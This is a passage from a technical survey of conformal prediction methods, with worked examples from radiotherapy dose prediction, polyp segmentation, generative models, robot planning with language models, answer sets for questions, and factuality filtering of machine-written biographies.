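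Rare, extreme errors don't affect the quantile score, but it allows more misses. It gives no guarantee for one patient in ten, and for the rest, a tenth of the points may fall outside their intervals. Those points could include all of a small organ such as the spinal cord. Separate thresholds for the targets, the organs at risk and the rest of the body reduce this danger, but it remains because the organs still share one threshold. The separate thresholds also halved the width of the intervals in the targets, where the network is more accurate. Each region has its own 90 percent guarantee, but all three guarantees are certain to hold together for only 70 percent of patients, because each could fail for a different tenth.

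Another refinement divides each error by how much the 16 networks' predictions differ at that point, so that intervals are wider where the prediction is less certain. With one threshold for the whole body, this narrowed the quantile intervals everywhere, most of all in the targets, where they went from 17.9 to 8.6 Gy. When each region already had its own threshold, it made a large difference only in the rest of the body. With the maximum score, it mostly widened the intervals, which grew to the full 80 Gy in the organs at risk, because a single point where all the networks predict the same wrong dose gets a huge score.

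A better network would not remove all of the remaining width. The dose falls steeply at the edge of a target, so a shift of a few millimetres produces large errors there. Doctors may also accept several plans for the same patient. One plan might give a low dose to the left parotid gland, which makes saliva, and a high dose to the right, while another does the reverse. Intervals wide enough for both plans also allow a high dose to both glands, which no doctor would want. The prediction set is a box, with one interval per point, so it ignores how the doses at different points depend on each other.

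### Conformal risk control

The quantile score counts each patient as a success or a failure, but sometimes the size of the mistake matters more. A network that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel) in colonoscopy images may miss 2 percent of a polyp or half of it, and a yes-or-no guarantee treats the two alike. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that limits the expected value of a loss instead.

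1. The network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp. For a setting λ between 0 and 1, mark every pixel whose probability is at least 1 − λ. A higher λ marks more pixels.
2. For each of n calibration images, compute the loss, here the share of the true polyp's pixels left unmarked.
3. Choose the smallest λ for which

   n/(n+1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

   where B is the largest possible loss.
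4. Use this λ for new images.

The largest possible loss here is B = 1, when the network misses the whole polyp. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most (0.1 × 1,001 − 1)/1,000 = 0.0991, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point below α. With 50 calibration images, the limit would be 0.082.

The term B/(n+1) stands in for the new image's loss, which could be as high as B. The chosen λ keeps the average loss over all n+1 images at or below α even in this worst case, so it also does so with the real loss. It therefore cannot be lower than λ*, the smallest setting at which the real average is at most α. The value of λ* does not depend on the order of the images, and the new image is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at λ* is their average, at most α. The loss never rises as λ grows, so the expected loss at the chosen λ is at most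 α too.

Split conformal prediction is a special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the answer and 0 otherwise. For Czuber's 19 counts and α = 0.1, the losses can total at most 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1. So one score can lie above the threshold, which is therefore the 18th smallest score, as before.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,781 polyp images from several public collections, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing in each of 1,000 random splits. With a limit of 10 percent, the network missed an average of 9.87 percent of the polyp, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. They also tried it on photographs containing several objects. With 4,000 photographs for calibration, the network's list left out an average of 9.96 percent of the objects in a photograph. Because the polyp images came from one shuffled pool, the experiment does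 not show how well the method would work at a hospital with different equipment.

The network could miss 10 percent on average by missing a thin rim of every polyp, or by outlining nine polyps perfectly and overlooking the tenth. Both outcomes satisfy the same guarantee, but their consequences for patients differ. A user who fears overlooked polyps could instead use a loss of 1 whenever the network misses more than half of a polyp, and 0 otherwise.

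The loss must never rise with λ, which excludes some natural choices. Enlarging the mask cannot make it miss more of the polyp, but it can raise or lower the share of marked pixels that are healthy. For losses that can both rise and fall, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail completely, with an expected loss close to B. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is more cautious than necessary if the loss fluctuates a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies such losses directly, and one of its test cases is the share of marked pixels that are healthy.

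Limiting the missed share also does not limit how much healthy tissue the network marks, so a poor network can meet the target by marking most of the image. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune the polyp network that builds the later calibration step into training. This reduced false positives by an average of 23 to 42 percent across the limits tested. Other researchers use risk control for text, where the loss can be the presence of false claims.

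### Balls around samples

Risk control suits polyp segmentation because adjusting one setting produces an ordered series of masks, from almost nothing to the whole image. A taxi's possible destinations have no such order. They may form separate clusters, such as a station, an airport and a museum, and any single box or ellipse that contains them all also contains the streets in between.

A generative model draws random plausible outputs for a given input, and these can determine the shape of the prediction set. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model in four steps.

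1. For each calibration example, draw K samples from the model.
2. The score is the distance from the true output to the nearest sample.
3. Compute the threshold from the scores as usual.
4. For a new input, draw K samples and return every point whose distance from at least one sample is no more than the threshold.

The prediction set for a position on a map is a collection of discs of equal size, which may overlap. For a single number, it is a collection of intervals. Suppose a model estimates the price of a watch from a photograph without knowing the brand, and its four samples are $120, $150, $1,050 and $1,150. With a threshold of $60, the prediction set runs from $60 to $210 and from $990 to $1,210. A single interval covering both ranges would include the implausible prices between them.

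The usual guarantee holds because the model draws samples the same way for the calibration examples and the new one. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with image generators whose probabilities are hard to compute. It also needs a sensible distance between outputs, which free text lacks. Wang and colleagues used 40 samples when the output was one number and 1,000 when it was two numbers. More samples give smaller sets, but the sets also break into many isolated pieces that are hard to interpret. If the model can compute each sample's probability, dropping the least probable samples removes some of these pieces.

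Drawing samples can take a lot of computation. Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, mention a climate model that took about 250,000 processor-hours to simulate one year. Existing methods draw the same number of samples for every input, which is wasteful. On a straight road, two samples may be enough to predict where a taxi will be in 300 metres. At a junction with three equally likely exits, all the samples miss the true exit 44 percent of the time with two samples, 13 percent with five and 4 percent with eight. If such misses are common, the threshold has to grow until the discs reach from one exit to the next. All inputs share the threshold, so the discs on straight roads grow too.

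Zheng and Zhu let the number of samples depend on the input. On separate labelled examples, they draw a large pool of samples once and estimate how much each additional sample would increase the prediction set's coverage and size. They fit a model that predicts these increases from the input, and use it to choose the number of samples for each input while keeping the average within a budget. Calibration uses other examples, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

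For taxi routes in Porto, the method used an average of five samples per taxi, with two for taxis on through-roads and up to eight for those near junctions. At the same coverage, its prediction sets were about 37 percent smaller than with five samples for every taxi. The sets were about 13 percent smaller for the angles in a protein's backbone and 12 percent smaller on artificial data. Varying the number of samples at random on the artificial data made the sets 6 percent larger.

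*Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) instead groups the samples into clusters and adapts the regions to them. In one of Zheng and Zhu's artificial tests, plain balls with five samples per input gave an average set size of 3.29, and clustering reduced this to 2.55. Choosing the number of samples by input reduced it to 1.54 without any clustering. No allocation of samples helps if the model never generates the true kind of outcome. For example, a taxi model that has never seen a newly opened road will miss it however many samples are drawn.

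These outputs all have only a few dimensions, and balls around samples work badly in high dimensions. Suppose an output consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and the generative model is perfect. The true output lies about 55 units from the centre of the distribution. Its distance from a random sample is about 78, and even the nearest of 100 samples is about 76 away. A single ball around the centre would therefore be smaller than any of the 100 balls around the samples.

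### Regions from a learned transformation

A *normalizing flow* is a generative network that turns points from a simple bell-shaped distribution into realistic outputs and can also run backwards. *CONTRA* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026) runs the network backwards to convert each true output into its point in the simple distribution, and uses that point's distance from the centre as the score. The calibrated threshold is the radius of a ball around the centre, and running the ball forwards through the network gives the prediction region. The network bends and stretches the ball to fit the outputs but never tears it, so the region is always in one piece.

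*Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (2021) also builds regions in a learned space. Its method maps only a grid of points back to the output space and places balls around them, so it has some of the difficulties of using balls.

The table compares the volumes of 90 percent regions in three of Fang and colleagues' experiments, with the volume of the flow's region set to 1. For boxes and ellipses, it gives the result from the better of the methods they tried.

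| Task | Flow | Balls around samples | Ellipse | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi destination (2 numbers) | 1 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| River flow at two sites | 1 | 1.36 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| River flow at four sites | 1 | 1.9 | 44 | 18.5 |

Boxes and ellipses do far worse with four outputs than with two, because their wasted space multiplies with each dimension. The flow's regions are not always the smallest, though. In a task with only 460 training examples, predicting the heating and cooling needs of buildings, the balls were about 10 percent smaller.

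The region is a single piece, which makes it easier to describe than a scatter of discs. But if the true outputs form two separate clusters, the region has to include some of the space between them. The flow also becomes harder to train as the number of outputs grows, and it needs more data and a more complicated network. Someone who prefers another kind of predictor can keep it and train a flow on its errors, but this uses a further share of the data.

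In *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same flow method and compared it with eight others on 13 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. All the methods had the right marginal coverage. The flow method was among the three with the most even coverage across inputs, and balls of a fixed size were among the least even. A fixed number of equal balls has a limited total volume, which may be too small for a very uncertain input. The methods that draw samples for each input took 100 to 200 times as long to run. Tests on small colour pictures with 3,072 numbers each led to similar conclusions. The flow method can therefore run on outputs of this size, although a person can't necessarily use the valid regions it produces.

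The methods differ in what they need from the model and in what they can show a person:

| Method | What the model must provide | What a person can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Interval at every point | One prediction per point | Two maps, of the lowest and highest doses, though neither need be a possible plan |
| Risk control for a mask | A probability per pixel | One outline on the image |
| Balls around samples | Random samples | Discs on a map for two outputs; for an image, only the samples |
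| Learned transformation | A flow that runs in both directions | One connected shape for two outputs; for an image, only examples from the region |

When the prediction set is built with a flow or with balls, a computer can quickly check whether a given image belongs to it. This doesn't help a doctor much, because the doctor has no particular image to check, and a few examples from a region in 3,072 dimensions give little idea of its extremes.

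Brodeur and colleagues recommend applying the guarantee to clinically important properties of the plan rather than to the dose at each point. For example, the average dose to one parotid gland is a single number per patient, so ordinary split conformal prediction can give an interval for it. A doctor can compare that interval directly with the dose the gland tolerates. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to image generators. It extends risk control to guarantees about a property of the generated images, such as not being copies of memorised training images, rather than describing a set of possible images.

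## Question answering: sets of answers sampled from a language model

Free text has too many possible outputs to list. But a multiple-choice question with four options lists its possible answers, so the language model works as a classifier with four labels, and split conformal prediction needs no changes.

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the method with LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. For each question, they took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. Because the wording of the prompt affects these probabilities, they averaged them over ten prompts with different worked examples. The score of each option was one minus its probability.

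With a 90 percent target, average coverage reached at least 90 percent in every subject. The sets averaged 2.4 options for marketing and 3.7 for formal logic. A procedure that ignored the question and returned all four options nine times in ten would average 3.6, so the formal logic sets were of almost no use. Lowering the target to 80 percent did not help, because the sets then averaged 3.2 options, the same as returning all four options eight times in ten. In most subjects, sets with a single option contained the correct answer close to 90 percent of the time, so a user could accept those answers and send the other questions to a person.

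Coverage fell when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, it fell to about 83 percent. The drop was smaller between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the sets to improve the model's answer. It deletes the options outside the set and asks the model the question again with only the remaining ones. The second answer is wrong whenever the correct option was deleted, so accuracy in the second round cannot exceed the coverage of the sets.

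### A robot that asks for help

Most requests to a language model come without options to choose from. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had the model write the options. Their system, KnowNo, was for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. An instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls on the counter, and dangerous if one is metal. KnowNo handles each instruction in four steps.

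1. A language model, in most experiments Google's PaLM 2-L, reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D.
2. The program adds a fifth option, E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model gives each letter a probability, and the letters whose probability is above a calibrated threshold form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. If the right choice is E, the person says what to do.

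Ren and colleagues score each action by the probability of its letter rather than its full text, because the probability of a text depends heavily on its length. Option E ensures that the list always contains a correct choice, even when the model generates four wrong actions.

If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the plan's success rate. Ren and colleagues also wanted 99 percent confidence that their own calibration set would give the promised rate. With their 400 examples, they had to calibrate for about 89 percent to promise 85 percent. Labelling the examples took between one and a half and four hours.

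Some tasks take several actions, and each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. But the whole task can serve as one calibration example. Its score comes from the correct action that the model gave the lowest probability. If that action passes the threshold, all the other correct actions do too, so a single threshold covers the whole sequence.

The table gives results for real robots. The comparison rule adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. Ren and colleagues tuned this total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

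| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Options per set | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Comparison rule | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0 |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| | Comparison rule | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
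| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0 |

KnowNo chose the right plan at about the guaranteed rate and asked fewer questions than the comparison rule. It still asked at least once in 92 percent of the food-sorting trials. Many of these questions were unavoidable because the instructions left out some of the person's preferences. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks, since the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm carries it out. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E regardless of their content, the success rate for plans was still 87 percent, but the robot would have asked for help 86 percent of the time.

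### Who decides whether an answer is right

A short list of options works for a robot choosing among a few objects. A trivia question or a news summary has too many possible answers to list, so the model can only sample some of them at random. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", so checking for an exact text match can miss correct answers.

Calibration therefore needs a *correctness judge*, which is a rule, model or person that decides whether an answer to a calibration question is acceptable. The guarantee is that the set contains an answer this judge would accept, which may be incorrect if the judge makes mistakes.

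*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) used a different automatic test of correctness for each of three tasks. For trivia questions, the answer had to match a reference exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. A news summary had to share enough of its wording with one written by a person. For reports on chest X-rays, a second model extracted 14 labels, such as the presence of an enlarged heart, from the generated report and from the radiologist's, and all 14 had to match.

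Two of their examples show how such judges fail. In one, the radiologist described probable scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left. The generated report mentioned scarring only at the top of the right lung, and the judge accepted the report because the labels do not distinguish left from right. In the other, the first and nineteenth summaries of a news story both reported that part of a boat found off Oregon probably came from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, and that biologists considered the environmental threat small. The judge rejected the first and accepted the nineteenth because of slight differences in wording.

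Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds for real correctness if the judge errs only by rejecting good answers, although the sets may be larger than necessary. If the judge accepts bad answers, real coverage can be lower than guaranteed. For example, if the only accepted answer is wrong in 5 percent of the sets, real coverage may be only 85 percent under a 90 percent guarantee.

### Conformal language modeling

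Quach and colleagues build the prediction set by drawing answers from the model one at a time.

1. Draw an answer.
2. Reject it if its quality score is too low. They use the probability the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence in the whole set is high enough. This confidence can be, for instance, the quality of the best answer or the sum of all the qualities.
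5. Go back to step 1, up to a maximum of 20 draws.

If each sampled answer had a known, independent 30 percent chance of being correct, seven answers would be enough for 90 percent coverage, since 1 − 0.7⁷ is about 92 percent. In practice the probability is unknown and differs between questions, so the rule for when to stop sampling has to rely on the answers themselves.

The procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence. Ordinary calibration sorts one list of scores, so it cannot choose all three together. Quach and colleagues instead treat each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis and test it with the Learn Then Test method. They run the procedure on the calibration questions with one combination and count the misses, meaning sets without an accepted answer. The p-value is the probability of getting that many misses or fewer if the true miss rate were equal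 to the limit. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 10 percent, 80 misses give a p-value of about 2 percent. The combination passes if the p-value is at most 5 percent.

If a user tested 1,000 combinations whose miss rates were all just above the limit, nearly 50 would be expected to pass by luck. Quach and colleagues avoid this by using one part of the calibration data to order the combinations from most to least promising. They then test the combinations in that order on the other part and stop at the first failure. A bad combination can be approved only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The user can therefore choose any approved combination, such as the one with the smallest sets and the fewest unnecessary draws.

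The guarantee applies to the particular calibration set the user has. With 95 percent confidence, at least the target share of new questions will have an accepted answer in the set of answers sampled for them. The questions must be independent and come from one distribution, which excludes conversations where each prompt depends on the last. The model's settings must also stay the same, as in the audit of compressed models described earlier.

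Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, on news summaries, and on X-ray reports from a small model they trained. Across 100 trials per task, the average miss rate was often close to the limit and never above it. On trivia, stopping based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as stopping after a fixed number of draws. On the two tasks with longer texts, a fixed number of draws gave sets of about the same size, but stopping based on the quality of the best answer wasted fewer draws.

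The worked examples of summaries and X-ray reports used a coverage target of only 30 percent. In one X-ray example, the procedure stopped after five reports, none of which the judge accepted. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method gives no set, and this is bound to happen when the target is too high for the model.

### Answers the model never gives

A prediction set made of sampled answers can contain only answers that the model produced. If a correct answer appears among the samples for only 40 percent of questions, coverage cannot exceed 40 percent, whatever the threshold. Zheng and Zhu's taxi routes have the same problem, but the discs around those samples can grow until they reach the missing exit. This doesn't work for text, because there is no useful way to describe everything within a certain distance of the sampled answers.

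In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) measured this ceiling, the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples, for three small open models on six sets of questions. Each model reworded every question five times and answered each version ten times, for 50 samples per question, and a program grouped answers with the same meaning. The ceiling ranged from 21 to 100 percent. Coverage exactly equaled the ceiling in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and it reached the 90 percent target in only two.

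Coverage cannot exceed the ceiling, which is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples. A question without a correct sample gets the worst score, and if more than a tenth of the calibration questions are like this, the threshold usually rises so far that the set includes every sampled answer. One model had a ceiling of 37 percent on SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions. Its sets included every answer it had sampled but still missed the correct one 63 percent of the time. The sets looked precise because they averaged fewer than two different answers.

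A larger model helps only a little. Going from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 32-billion version raised the average ceiling from 61 to 66 percent. Sampling more answers has diminishing returns. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 10 percent, 20 samples include it 88 percent of the time and 40 samples 99 percent. If the probability is 0.1 percent, doubling the samples only raises the chance from 2 to 4 percent.

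### Four ways to deal with the ceiling

Researchers have proposed several solutions, and each changes what the user is promised.

One approach is to limit the guarantee to questions that the model can answer. Calibrating only on questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct gives 90 percent coverage for new questions of the same kind, but the user does not know which new questions those are. Azizi therefore trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model will produce a correct answer. If a share ρ of the questions it labels answerable are not, coverage among them is at least 1 − α − ρ and at most 1 − ρ. With a 90 percent target and ρ = 20 percent, coverage is between 70 and 80 percent.

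Over 78 evaluations with a target of 0.90, coverage averaged 0.65 on all questions and 0.74 on those a classifier predicted to be answerable. The gain comes from leaving out hard questions, not from better sets. Azizi excluded another 42 evaluations from these averages because the classifier was close to chance or had nothing to learn from. On PopQA, which has questions about both famous and obscure subjects, 19 of 20 evaluations failed a check of whether coverage was near the target.

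A second solution is to tell the user which targets are possible. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, draw 20 answers to each calibration question and count the questions without a correct one. If there are m of these among n questions, the lowest miss rate that their calibration can guarantee is

(m + 1) / (n + 1).

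With 400 such questions among 2,000, the limit is 20.04 percent, so the user can ask for 79 percent coverage but not 90. Li and colleagues' formula omits the 1 in the numerator, although their calibration rule, conformal risk control, requires it. The limit is an estimate. If the true rate is 20 percent, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points with 2,000 questions and 2.8 points with 200, so a user who picks a target just inside the limit may get slightly less coverage than promised.

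Li and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions. Coverage generally fell short of targets beyond the limit and was close to or above the other targets. The judge counted an answer as correct if its meaning was similar enough to the reference, and requiring greater similarity raised the limit. A claim that a model can reach 80 percent coverage therefore means little without a description of the judge.

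*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label, "Everything Else", that stands for every answer not yet seen, much like option E in KnowNo. A set with this label is always right, so any coverage target is achievable. But the user learns only that the answer may be something the model has not said, so the aim is to use the label as rarely as possible.

To do this, they estimate the total probability of the answers not yet seen, using a formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing that divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. If ten samples contain one answer five times, another twice and three others once each, the estimate is 3/10. Noorani and colleagues derive a similar formula for how much one more sample would reduce this probability, which is twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the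 number of samples. In this example, it gives 2 × 1/100, or 2 percentage points. The method keeps sampling while the expected reduction is above a cut-off, which is chosen to keep the average number of samples within a budget.

A sampled answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label's score is 2 minus the estimated probability of unseen answers. The label's score is therefore never lower than a sampled answer's, and the label enters a set only if the threshold is at least 1. Split calibration then guarantees that the set contains either the correct answer or the label.

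The table compares this method with conformal language modeling, which Noorani and colleagues modified to use the same label. Both methods drew the same number of samples on average.

| Task | Coverage target | Sets with the label, conformal language modeling | Sets with the label, Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 7% |
| School arithmetic | 95% | 70% | 16% |
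| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 25% |

The estimate of unseen answers measures how varied the model's answers are, not whether they are correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated probability of any other answer is zero, and the correct answer gets the worst possible score of 2. When this happens on more than a tenth of the calibration questions, a 90 percent target raises the threshold to 2, which puts the label for unseen answers in every set.

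Azizi's experiments suggest that this happens often with factual questions. Across 29 combinations of models and question sets, the Good–Turing estimate was only slightly better than chance at identifying questions without a correct sample. Noorani and colleagues' calibration step, without their adaptive sampling, added the label to 85 percent of the answer sets, and coverage including the label was 99 percent against a target of 90 percent. Azizi's own detector added it to 46 percent of the answer sets, with coverage of 92 percent, but the correct answer was missing from only 57 percent of the sets it labelled.

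The remaining option is to give a single answer or none. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this when translating instructions for robots into logical formulas, because a planning program can execute only one formula. It translates each formula back into ordinary language, compares the result with the instruction, and checks how often repeated translations agree. It accepts the formula if the combined score is good enough and otherwise abstains. Correctness is easier to judge here than for summaries, because a program can check whether two formulas are equivalent.

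Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that at most a share α of all instructions lead to an accepted but wrong formula. The error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α. If α is 5 percent and the system accepts a fifth of the instructions, a quarter of the accepted formulas could be wrong. When the calibration data cannot support the chosen α, the system abstains on every instruction, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

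The table shows what each solution would give a user who wants 90 percent reliability on 1,000 questions. It assumes that a correct answer appears among the samples for 800 of them, that the model's best single answer is right for 650, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The figures are averages.

| Solution | What the user is promised | Result for the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only answerable questions | 90% coverage where a correct answer was sampled | At least 720 sets contain a correct answer. The 200 hopeless questions also get sets, which may look no different. |
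| State the lowest possible risk | At most 80% coverage on all questions | About 800 sets contain a correct answer, but only if every set includes everything sampled. |
| Add a label for unseen answers | 90% of sets contain a correct answer or the label | At least 100 sets need the label, and many more if the method cannot tell which questions need it. |
| Abstain | At most 10% of questions get a wrong answer | At most 100 wrong answers. The system can answer up to 750 questions with a perfect score, but only about 290 with a worthless one. |

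## Machine-written biographies: removing doubtful claims

A language model that writes a short biography makes perhaps ten or twenty statements about the person, and often at least one of them is false. Conformal language modeling could return a set of biographies that probably includes a fully correct one, but the reader would have to find it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes returning a single text with the doubtful statements removed. With this method, *conformal factuality*, the probability that nothing false remains in the text is at least 1−α.

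This standard is hard to meet in a long text. If a biography makes 20 statements and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the whole text has only a 36 percent chance of being correct. To raise that to 80 percent, each statement would need a 98.9 percent chance of being true.

### Filtering the claims

The method has five steps.

1. A language model writes an answer, and a second prompt splits it into separate claims.
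2. Each claim gets a confidence score. For the *frequency score*, the model writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them support the claim.
3. For each of n calibration answers, a person marks the false claims. The answer's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold that removes all of them, which is the confidence score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as usual.
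5. For a new answer, the method deletes every claim that scores no higher than the threshold, and the model joins the remaining claims into prose.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine calibration biographies, one from each, have scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. For 80 percent, k = 8 and the threshold is 0.65. For 90 percent, k = 9 and the threshold is 0.90. For 95 percent, k = 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite. The table applies these thresholds to the biography of an invented architect.

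| Claim | Score | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was an architect | 0.95 | kept | kept | removed |
| She worked in California | 0.85 | kept | removed | removed |
| She was born in 1926 | 0.70 | kept | removed | removed |
| She designed a town hall | 0.40 | removed | removed | removed |
| She won a national prize | 0.20 | removed | removed | removed |

The usual proof applies to the score of each biography's most convincing false claim. With probability 8/10, the new biography's score is among the lowest eight of the ten, in which case the threshold of 0.65 removes that claim and all the other false ones. For a 95 percent guarantee, the method removes the whole biography, and the guarantee holds because an empty text contains no false claims.

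### Why a shortened text is a prediction set

Mohri and Hashimoto associate each text with its *entailment set*, which contains every statement that implies the text. The entailment set of "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes both "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky". The set contains the full truth exactly when the text is true, so the probability that the text is true is the coverage of the set.

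Deleting a claim makes the text less specific and its prediction set larger. An empty text follows from any answer, so its set contains every possible answer, as it would with an infinite threshold. The number of claims kept therefore measures efficiency.

Removing doubtful claims doesn't require listing the prediction set, so it works even though free text has too many possible answers to list. It can also achieve any confidence level, whereas a set of sampled answers cannot contain a correct answer that the model never gives. A higher confidence level requires removing more claims, which shortens the text.

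### How much of the text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 around the start of 2024. They asked it for biographies of 50 people from FActScore, a dataset for checking facts in biographies, and for answers to 50 questions that people had typed into Google and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled all the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in labels by paid crowd workers. They counted claims they could not verify as errors, but not subjective claims.

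| Task | Answers with no error, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

Deleting whole biographies at random could also reach the 80 percent target, but only by removing 73 percent of them. The filter kept about half of the claims, and with an 80 percent target it shortened most biographies by about half instead of deleting some and leaving others whole.

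Averaged over 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, the share of correct texts closely matched the target. For any one calibration set, the share could be well off the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That is more than twice the roughly 4 points that the finite-sample correction adds with 25 calibration answers. The blog post *On conformal prediction* points out that this ratio grows with the size of the calibration set.

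Filtering removed nearly all the claims from some biographies. GPT-4 described the architect Zelma Wilson as a pioneer of solar energy, gave the dates of her birth and death, and named two of her buildings. After filtering at 80 percent, only the claim that she was an American architect remained. The biography of a Colombian high jumper became a message that the model was uncertain and the reader should use a search engine. Both results count as successes. A reader of the shortened biography cannot tell whether the missing claims were false or merely had low scores.

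The last step, in which a language model writes the final prose, can also introduce errors. The guarantee assumes that the model neither adds nor drops claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of remaining claims beside the text so that users can check it.

### Famous and obscure people

The guarantee averages over all the people in the data. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) collected 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short biography of each. With a single threshold, the filtered biographies were much less reliable for people the model had probably seen little about during training.

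To correct this, they used the method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès had applied to the crime data, in which the threshold depends on chosen features. Here the feature was the number of views the person's Wikipedia page received in January 2023. The method kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, which brought the share of acceptable biographies close to the target for both groups.

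A biography counted as acceptable if at most three false claims remained. Cherian and colleagues chose this looser standard because the confidence scores predicted poorly which claims were false. The same framework works for any loss that cannot increase when claims are removed, such as whether any toxic statements remain.

### A confidence level for each question

Another way to keep more claims is to lower the confidence level when a question is hard. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. Filtering its four-sentence answer at 90 percent confidence removed nearly everything, while filtering at 63 percent kept almost all of it. Their method chooses the confidence level for each question in three steps.

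1. On labelled examples set aside for this purpose, find the highest confidence at which the filter still keeps at least 70 percent of each answer's claims.
2. Train a model to predict this level from features such as the length of the answer and the average score of its claims.
3. On other examples, calibrate a threshold that depends on the features and on the predicted level.

Among answers with a stated confidence between 70 and 80 percent, on average between 70 and 80 percent contain no false claims. The user can also require this within chosen groups, such as questions from one source. Step 3 has to include the predicted level among the features, because if the threshold were the same for all questions, only the overall average would be right, and answers labelled 60 percent could be as reliable as answers labelled 80 percent.

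They tested this on several thousand medical questions, using 100 random splits with 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. The stated confidences ranged from 50 to 85 percent and matched the observed shares of answers without a false claim. Most answers kept at least 70 percent of their claims. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. More than a third of answers given at 63 percent confidence contain a false claim, which is a lot for medical advice. For biographies, the stated confidence would rarely have been above 50 percent if no false claims had been allowed.

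### Learning a better score

If the confidence scores were perfect, the filter would remove only false claims. Cherian and colleagues combined four imperfect scores: the frequency score, the model's own estimate of the probability that the claim is correct, the probability it gives to the answer "true" when asked about the claim, and the claim's position in the text. They learned the weights for these scores by repeatedly running the whole conformal procedure on random halves of a training set and adjusting the weights to keep more claims.

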